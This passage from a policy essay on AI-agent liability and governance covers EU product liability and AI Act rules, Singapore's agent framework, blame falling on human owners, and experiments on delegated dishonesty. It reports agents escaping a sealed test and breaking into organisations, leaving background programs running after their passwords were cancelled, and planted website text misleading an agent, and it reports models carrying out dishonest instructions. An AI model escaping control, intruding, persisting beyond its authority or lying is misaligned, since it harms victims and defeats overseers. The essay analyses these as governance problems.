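| File firm | The same, if a safe agent would have kept a copy or asked first | Its agent correctly carried out a clear instruction |

The diagnosis firm might also argue that its agent only supplied information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In a 2021 case under the old rules, *VI v Krone-Verlag*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a health column's wrong advice about how long to leave grated horseradish on the skin did not make the newspaper defective. The argument is weak here because the software itself deleted the files, without anyone having to read the agent's advice and act on it. The argument would be stronger if an agent only told the woman to delete the folder and she did so.

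She still has to prove a defect, her damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive helps her prove the defect and the causal link. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, perhaps with the assistant's messages and the time of the deletion, the court can order the firms to disclose relevant evidence. They may have to compile it into a form she can understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.

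If the assistant firm fails to disclose its logs as ordered, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows an obvious malfunction, and deleting family photographs to free up space looks like one. Causation is then fairly easy to establish, because lost files are the typical result of a defect in software that deletes things.

Her claim against the diagnosis firm is harder, since she might have to explain why its model misread the folder. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the rest. She must argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden plan to use less demanding wording than "excessive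 difficulties", which might help claimants there.

Suppose the court holds the assistant firm and the diagnosis firm liable. Each is liable for the full €2,400, so the woman can collect all of it from whichever is easier to sue. National law governs how the firms then share the loss. If she collected from the assistant firm and a court put 70% of the loss on the diagnosis firm, the assistant firm would recover €1,680 and bear €720 itself. It would bear the full €2,400 if the diagnosis firm were bankrupt, or if the diagnosis firm were a small business and the contract between them ruled out recovery, which the Directive allows for small software makers. No contract between the firms can reduce what they owe the woman.

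The job of finding the exact step that went wrong therefore falls to the firms, when they argue over the 70%, and not to the consumer. The firms are better placed to do it because they have the logs and can agree in advance on what to record.

The rules also help when an untraceable outsider started the harm. If a stranger had planted the false description of the folder on a website that the diagnosis agent read, the firms could not reduce their liability by blaming the stranger. The woman would still need to show that the product was defective, for instance because it relied on any website to decide what to delete.

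Her position is worse if she bought the three agents separately and connected them herself. A manufacturer does not take responsibility for a combination just by making it technically possible or by recommending another brand. No assistant firm would then be liable for the whole, and she would have to prove a defect in at least one agent. A court would still consider the foreseeable effects of the other agents when deciding whether each one was defective, but each firm could plausibly blame another firm's agent.

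### What the Directive leaves out

Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Matthias's stranded executive would therefore recover nothing for the damaged deal. A job applicant rejected by a biased pipeline has to rely on discrimination law. Shambaugh could not claim for his damaged reputation either, unless the attack had caused him a medically recognised psychological injury.

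The Directive also applies to those who make or supply products, rather than those who use them carelessly, so an operator that gives a sound agent a reckless instruction is not liable under it. But an operator can become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent and then using it commercially, or by building a product for its own business. A firm that assembles its own pipeline might therefore count as a manufacturer, and its suppliers may not bear all the liability.

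### The AI Act's duties before any harm

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit decisions and assessing students, as well as safety components in regulated products such as lifts. The Act places duties on providers, the firms that develop these systems and put them on the market, and on deployers. Someone who runs an agent as a private hobby is not a deployer, so Rathbun's operator might have had no duties under the Act even in Europe.

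Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too readily, override its output and stop it. The system must also record events automatically. The deployer must monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend its use and report the problem. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

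This would give the employer in the earlier hiring example a duty to notice what its recruiter's forgotten setting was doing. Six months is short, though, because an applicant may not suspect bias until others report the same experience, and the logs of her rejection may be gone by then.

The Act also allocates duties along the supply chain. A deployer becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. An employer that adapts a general office agent to reject job applicants could easily become a provider in this last way. The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, unless it had clearly ruled out such use. Firms that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical access they will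 give, though many free and open-source components are exempt.

Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents |
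| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine those developers |
| 2 December 2027 | Oversight, logging, deployer and supply-chain duties for uses such as hiring, credit and education |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices |

A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt from these duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives providers a reason not to change old designs, but agents change so often that few may stay exempt for long. The Omnibus also introduced fines for breaching the supply-chain duties.

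The delay also weakens the Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it lacks logging that the law requires. The AI Act will not require logging for most of 2027, and will then require it only for high-risk systems. An assistant that tidies laptops is unlikely to count as high-risk, so the rule would probably not help the woman in the example.

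### One system or several?

The Act defines an AI system but gives no rule for where one system ends and the next begins. Suppose three firms' agents screen job applicants together. If they form one system, somebody has to be its provider and assess the whole. If they form three, each provider can assess its own agent alone and miss most of a combined bias like the one Wu and colleagues found with Gemini 3.

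Splitting up a task might also take some agents out of the high-risk category, because the Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory step. An agent that reformats résumés could qualify. But a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so an agent that scores applicants would be hard to exempt.

The Act partly addresses interaction. High-risk systems must withstand errors from contact with other systems, which a provider could hardly ensure if its agent accepted every message as true. Their technical documentation must also describe such contact. But the written agreements along the supply chain depend on the firms knowing one another. They suit a vendor that rents a model from a developer, but not firms whose agents meet on a website or read the same public page. The logging duty also doesn't require separate firms to use identifiers that would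 let an investigator link their logs.

Supervision can be split in the same way. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, a department of the Commission, generally supervises an AI system when the same company or group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. National authorities supervise most others, including outside deployers. The AI Office could therefore supervise one agent in a pipeline while one or more national authorities supervise the rest. The European Union text requires these authorities to cooperate, but they could still all give low priority to a failure that arises between two agents.

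### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new product rules, and it would have filled some of the gaps in product liability. The directive dealt with negligence claims, which national laws govern, and would have covered any loss those laws compensate, including financial loss and discrimination. Both companies and individuals could have used it.

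The hard part of such a claim is linking a person's carelessness to what an AI system did. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed this link if the claimant proved the carelessness, showed that it had probably influenced the system's output, and proved that the output had led to the damage. The court could also have ordered firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The rejected job applicant might therefore have obtained the employer's settings and not had to explain how the model had used them.

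In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it later that year. Governments and the European Parliament had made little progress on it. Industry groups argued that the AI Act and the new product rules made it unnecessary, and the Commission was trying to reduce regulation generally. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the decision was a response to American pressure.

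Axel Voss, the German MEP steering the proposal through Parliament, objected that the withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty and mostly benefit large technology companies. Consumer groups also wanted new liability rules. Their case is strongest for the harms that the Product Liability Directive excludes, because those victims still depend on 27 national liability systems. Even under the proposal, however, they would have had to prove that somebody was careless, so it would not have helped a victim of an agent whose makers and operator had all taken reasonable care.

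### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first serious test of the AI Act concerns an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and break-ins at three outside organisations by an Anthropic model. The Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. That was about three weeks after Hugging Face locked out the last of OpenAI's agents.

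By early September the Commission had asked some developers of advanced models, which it did not name, about security, safety and copyright (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026)). On 9 October its panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on losing control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Virkkunen told the panel that the requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

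Euronews reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was still assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

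The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and on a plain reading the exemption seems to cover OpenAI's unreleased research model.

Bloomberg's sources suggested a way around the exemption: treating the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this some support, because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption covered everything before release, the reference to development would have little effect. The other model in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a commercial product. If it was already on the European market in July, OpenAI can hardly argue that its tests came before release.

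Another argument is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. OpenAI's agents did reach the real world, but their accidental escape from a sealed test does not fit that description well. The Commission's case therefore looks stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the research model. This would be strange, because it would give a developer the most freedom with the models it considers least ready for release.

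The Commission may also have difficulty imposing a fine because the break-in ended before it had the power to do so. It could avoid this problem by relying on failures that continued after 2 August, if it finds any. Any fine would go to the public budget, so Hugging Face would have to sue under national law to recover its losses.

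## A named human for every agent: Singapore's framework and its critics

Singapore chose voluntary guidance, which it could publish well before the EU's oversight duties for high-risk AI start in December 2027. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued a framework for organisations that use agents. The minister responsible, Josephine Teo, admitted that it was "still not as fully fleshed out as we would like" (The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026)). IMDA published a fuller version in May, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), after feedback from more than 60 companies.

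The framework's central principle is that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Management advice often shortens this to a rule that every agent needs a named human owner. IMDA's wording is looser because it lets a firm tie an agent's identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent.

### What an agent may do

IMDA separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what steps to take). An agent that can read files but not change them can do little damage, however freely it plans. Firms should give each agent only the tools and data it needs. They should also build limits into the software where possible, because an agent can ignore a line in its prompt but can't use a tool that the software blocks.

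Dayos, an automation company, describes how it applied this to its own IT helpdesk. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. An AI agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

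The scoring may understate the risk of password resets. A password is easy to reset again, but if the agent first resets it for an impostor, the firm may not be able to undo what the impostor does with the new password.

### Who has which duty

IMDA's framework describes a supply chain that runs from the model's developer, through firms that provide platforms, tools and finished systems, to the deployer and its users. Most of its advice is for deployers. It tells them to settle in contracts who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and to limit what an agent is used for if its supplier reveals too little about how it works. The framework gives developers few duties, so it does little about a harmful trait in a model's weights, which a deployer cannot repair.

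Within a firm, leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and monitor them, security teams test their defences, and users follow the rules and report faults. PwC Singapore says its report-drafting agents have a "use case owner" who is accountable for whether the system suits its purpose and has proper human oversight. This is close to Thompson's idea of naming an overseer in advance.

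### When a human must approve

IMDA accepts that humans can't continuously watch every agent. It recommends requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as deleting data, making payments or sending messages, and when an agent behaves unusually. Requests for approval should be short and make the risk clear. If no supervisor can be reached, the software should refuse the action. This last rule would be especially useful when an operator has stopped paying attention, because the agent couldn't take these actions without a reply.

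People who approve many requests may stop reading them. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. But a low rejection rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a reviewer rejects one request in 100. If one in 100 is faulty, the reviewer may be catching every faulty request, but if five in 100 are faulty, the reviewer is missing at least four. A firm could check by adding requests with known faults and counting how many the reviewer catches.

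### Several agents at once

IMDA warns that if one agent invents an inventory figure, later agents could order far too much. Agents can also work against each other, as when one offers refunds to settle complaints and another blocks them to protect revenue. Pricing agents at different firms might settle on higher prices without being told to collude.

Firms should therefore test agents together as well as separately, which might reveal a combined bias like the one Wu and colleagues found with Gemini 3. IMDA also recommends limiting shared memory and having agents exchange messages in fixed formats instead of free text. A field that accepts only numbers would block a hidden instruction to spread an idea, but not a dose of 400 mg that should have been 40 mg.

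IMDA gives the least advice about agents that belong to different organisations. It acknowledges that outcomes are then harder to test and predict, but it doesn't say how those organisations should divide responsibility for a failure that arises between their agents.

### Voluntary, with little evidence of results

The framework is voluntary, but firms remain legally accountable for their agents, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. In May, the MP Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to turn the framework into enforceable rules for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information, MDDI (2026), did not specify any conditions. When asked in July whether it would require human oversight of fully automated decisions, MDDI made no commitment and pointed to existing laws, such as those on fair employment.

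Pressure grew after an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian national healthcare database. In October, a minister told Singapore's Parliament that the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for agents (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). A week later, the government launched a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) links the kit to reports of agents acting in unintended ways.

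Most of the evidence that anyone uses the framework comes from the case studies printed in it, in which organisations describe their own practices. These show that firms can follow the advice, but not that following it reduces harm. One contributor, Workday, describes the safeguards on its internal recruiting agent while defending itself against the Mobley lawsuit over the software it sells.

A trial by Google and Singaporean agencies is more informative because it reports failures. They tested agents that operate a computer as a person would, including one that helped people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, that agent included personal details the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning sometimes treated the details as relevant or assumed that it had to use all available information. This supports IMDA's advice to test the whole process, not just the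 final output, though the trial did not compare firms that follow the framework with firms that don't.

### Agents whose owner has gone

An agent's scheduled tasks can keep running after the employee responsible for it changes jobs or the hobbyist who set it up loses interest. IMDA recommends a central register that issues every agent's identity, tracks its permissions and lets the firm remove agents it no longer needs. It also recommends limiting permissions to a set time or session. But the framework has no procedure for when an owner leaves, so a firm could follow it closely and still have a register that lists former employees as owners.

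| Remedy | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Lists each agent and who answers for it | Staff set up agents without registering them, or nobody updates the names |
| Expiry date | Stops an agent unless someone renews it | The owner renews it without looking, or an essential agent stops at a bad moment |
| Handover | Passes an agent to a new owner | The new owner gets the title but not the prompts, memory files or passwords |
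| Authority to stop | Lets someone on duty shut down an agent without its owner's consent | That person fears blame for an unnecessary interruption |

Expiry dates could greatly reduce the number of agents running without an owner. Suppose a firm has 200 agents, each with a different owner, and 15% of the owners leave each year. With no handovers, 30 agents have no owner after one year and about 77 after three (200 × (1 − 0.85³)). Now suppose the firm replaces departing staff and their agents, and every agent stops after 90 days unless its owner renews it. An abandoned agent then runs for 45 days on average, so about four agents (30 × 45 ÷ 365) would be running without an owner at any time.

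Expiry dates work less well when the owner is still there but has lost interest. The operator who left an agent running for six days after its attack on Shambaugh could have renewed it with one click. Renewal should therefore require some review by the owner, such as checking a sample of the agent's recent actions. The expiry date must also cover anything the agent has started. Cancelling Ash's passwords would not have stopped the two background programs it left running in the laboratory trial.

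Nobody seems to have independently counted abandoned agents. Many of the published percentages come from surveys by companies that sell software for managing agents, and the managers surveyed have to estimate how many agents they have lost track of. The laboratory trial and the attack on Shambaugh show that agents can run unattended, but not how often they do. Moltbook's claimed number of agents works out to about 88 per human account. Few people could keep track of that many, but many of the agents may never have done anything, so the ratio is weak evidence of abandonment.

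Better figures could come from Singapore's public sector. GovTech, the government's technology agency, is building an internal register of agents and the officers responsible for them, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Publishing how many agents turned out to have no responsible officer would provide a useful first estimate. The MP Tin Pei Ling has proposed a national registry that would let outsiders check an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, said agents "cannot answer for us" and supported the proposal's aims, but said only that the government would assess whether such a registry might eventually be needed.

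### The moral crumple zone

The main objection to naming an owner is that the person named may take the blame for something they could not control. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here a human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and those who built it. One of Elish's cases is the Air France crash of 2009, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over. Public accounts focused heavily on the pilots' errors.

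Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, looked for a similar pattern in ordinary workplaces. They interviewed 16 American workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) for about 90 minutes each. The doctors could reject the AI's suggestions and made the final decision. In management, the AI's schedules and recommendations became the default, and workers had to justify departing from them. The bankers had the least control. Software approved or refused each loan, and the bankers had to explain its decision to the customer. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one said, as quoted in SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026).

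Lee and colleagues call this mismatch an "accountability-authority asymmetry". The bankers wanted reasons they could give customers and a way to report circumstances the software could not detect, such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. SmarterArticles also describes a multi-year field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, in which Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić likewise found that employers expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made.

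The interviews are better evidence that workers have to explain such decisions than that they are punished for them. Lee and colleagues count both as accountability, but having to explain a refusal is much less serious than losing one's job over it. The software also mostly gave recommendations, schedules or loan decisions, unlike an agent that sends emails and edits files. Because all the bankers were in the same position, the study can't separate the effect of the AI's role from that of working in a bank.

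In a longer pipeline, the person at the end may be even more exposed to blame. SmarterArticles summarises a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* that describes a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes over the steps of an agent's work. If everyone involved in the earlier steps feels less responsible, the employee who signs off the result is the easiest person to blame. But the people behind the earlier steps are still answerable even if they feel less responsible, and on Kiener's account they still have to explain their part.

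### Experts who want both a name and a system

In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked an international panel of AI experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail". Renieris, Kiron, Mills and Kleppe reported the answers of 29 experts, and SmarterArticles reproduces them. 55% agreed and 17% strongly agreed (21 people in total), while 17% disagreed to some degree and 10% were neutral. The survey recorded the expectations of a small, invited panel and did not measure how often such governance has failed.

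Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore warned of a future excuse: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement and argued that treating agents this way does not necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management thought it might be fine for lower-stakes decisions.

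The article recommends naming a human who is accountable for every decision. It also recommends governing the whole system, including the developers and the deploying firm. SmarterArticles describes a tension between the two, because a name is much easier to produce than a system of shared responsibility, and a court or newspaper will look for the name first. They are compatible if the name is used to identify whom to ask, not to decide who is liable. Outsiders may need only the firm's name and a working contact, so the individual owner's name can be kept within the firm.

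### Power, time and information

The best reply to the crumple-zone objection is that an owner should have enough power, time and information to do the job. Owners need to be able to stop an agent or withdraw its permissions without first persuading a sales department, and they need access to its instructions, logs and past failures. The bankers in the interviews had no such power and little of the information, so naming them as owners would only have changed who was blamed. The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act follow similar reasoning.

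Time is probably the hardest to provide. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that as agents produce more code, human reviewers formally approve more than they understand, and that adding automated checks makes this worse. Suppose agents propose 200 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours. One person working an eight-hour day could review 48, or 24%, so an employer that makes this person accountable for all 200 is asking for something impossible.

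The paper suggests making people responsible for batches of work or for the whole system instead of each decision. The owner would decide how many changes the agents may propose, which ones need a full review and when to stop, all of which one person can control. If the employer refuses to let the owner reduce the volume, responsibility moves up to whoever refused.

Making a department the owner, as IMDA allows, protects individuals from unfair blame but can bring back the problem of many hands. A sensible arrangement is to have the department own the agent and give one person at a time the duty and authority to stop it. If the recorded owner is a supervising agent, the register should also show which human supervises that agent.

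### Vague goals and honesty

Owners also have to answer for their instructions, and a vague instruction can make it easier to be dishonest. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. Some reported the roll themselves, while others had a machine report it and instructed the machine in one of three ways.

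| Who reported, and how the machine got its instructions | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant reported the rolls | About 95% |
| A machine, following an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| A machine, trained on examples the participant chose | About 50% |
| A machine, given a goal between accuracy and profit | 12–16% |

To cheat with explicit rules, a participant had to write a plain lie, such as "if the roll is 2, report 6". Moving a dial towards profit had the same effect without the participant having to write the lie out. The large differences between the methods are good evidence that the form of an instruction matters. The percentages are not good estimates of how many managers would commit fraud through an agent, because the sums were small and some participants may have thought the experiment allowed them to choose profit.

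In later experiments, participants gave written instructions to language models or to other people. The models were far more likely than the people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly prohibiting the particular kind of cheating was the most effective safeguard, and general appeals to ethics worked less well. Newer models may refuse more often, but an operator can add a specific prohibition without waiting for them.

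An operator who tells a sales agent to "do whatever it takes" to meet a target may get lies that the operator would never have asked for in writing. This makes it harder to tell whether a harm was unintended, because the operator may sincerely deny ordering any lie and still have chosen a vague goal because it was convenient not to know how the agent would reach it.

In IMDA's framework, the payments company Ant International describes a tool that could make such ignorance harder to maintain. A user states a goal in plain language, and the software turns it into written steps for the user to confirm before the agent runs. If one of the steps is to mislead a customer, the user has to approve it. Users who confirm the steps without reading them get little protection from the tool, but they can hardly claim afterwards that the agent misled the customer without their approval.
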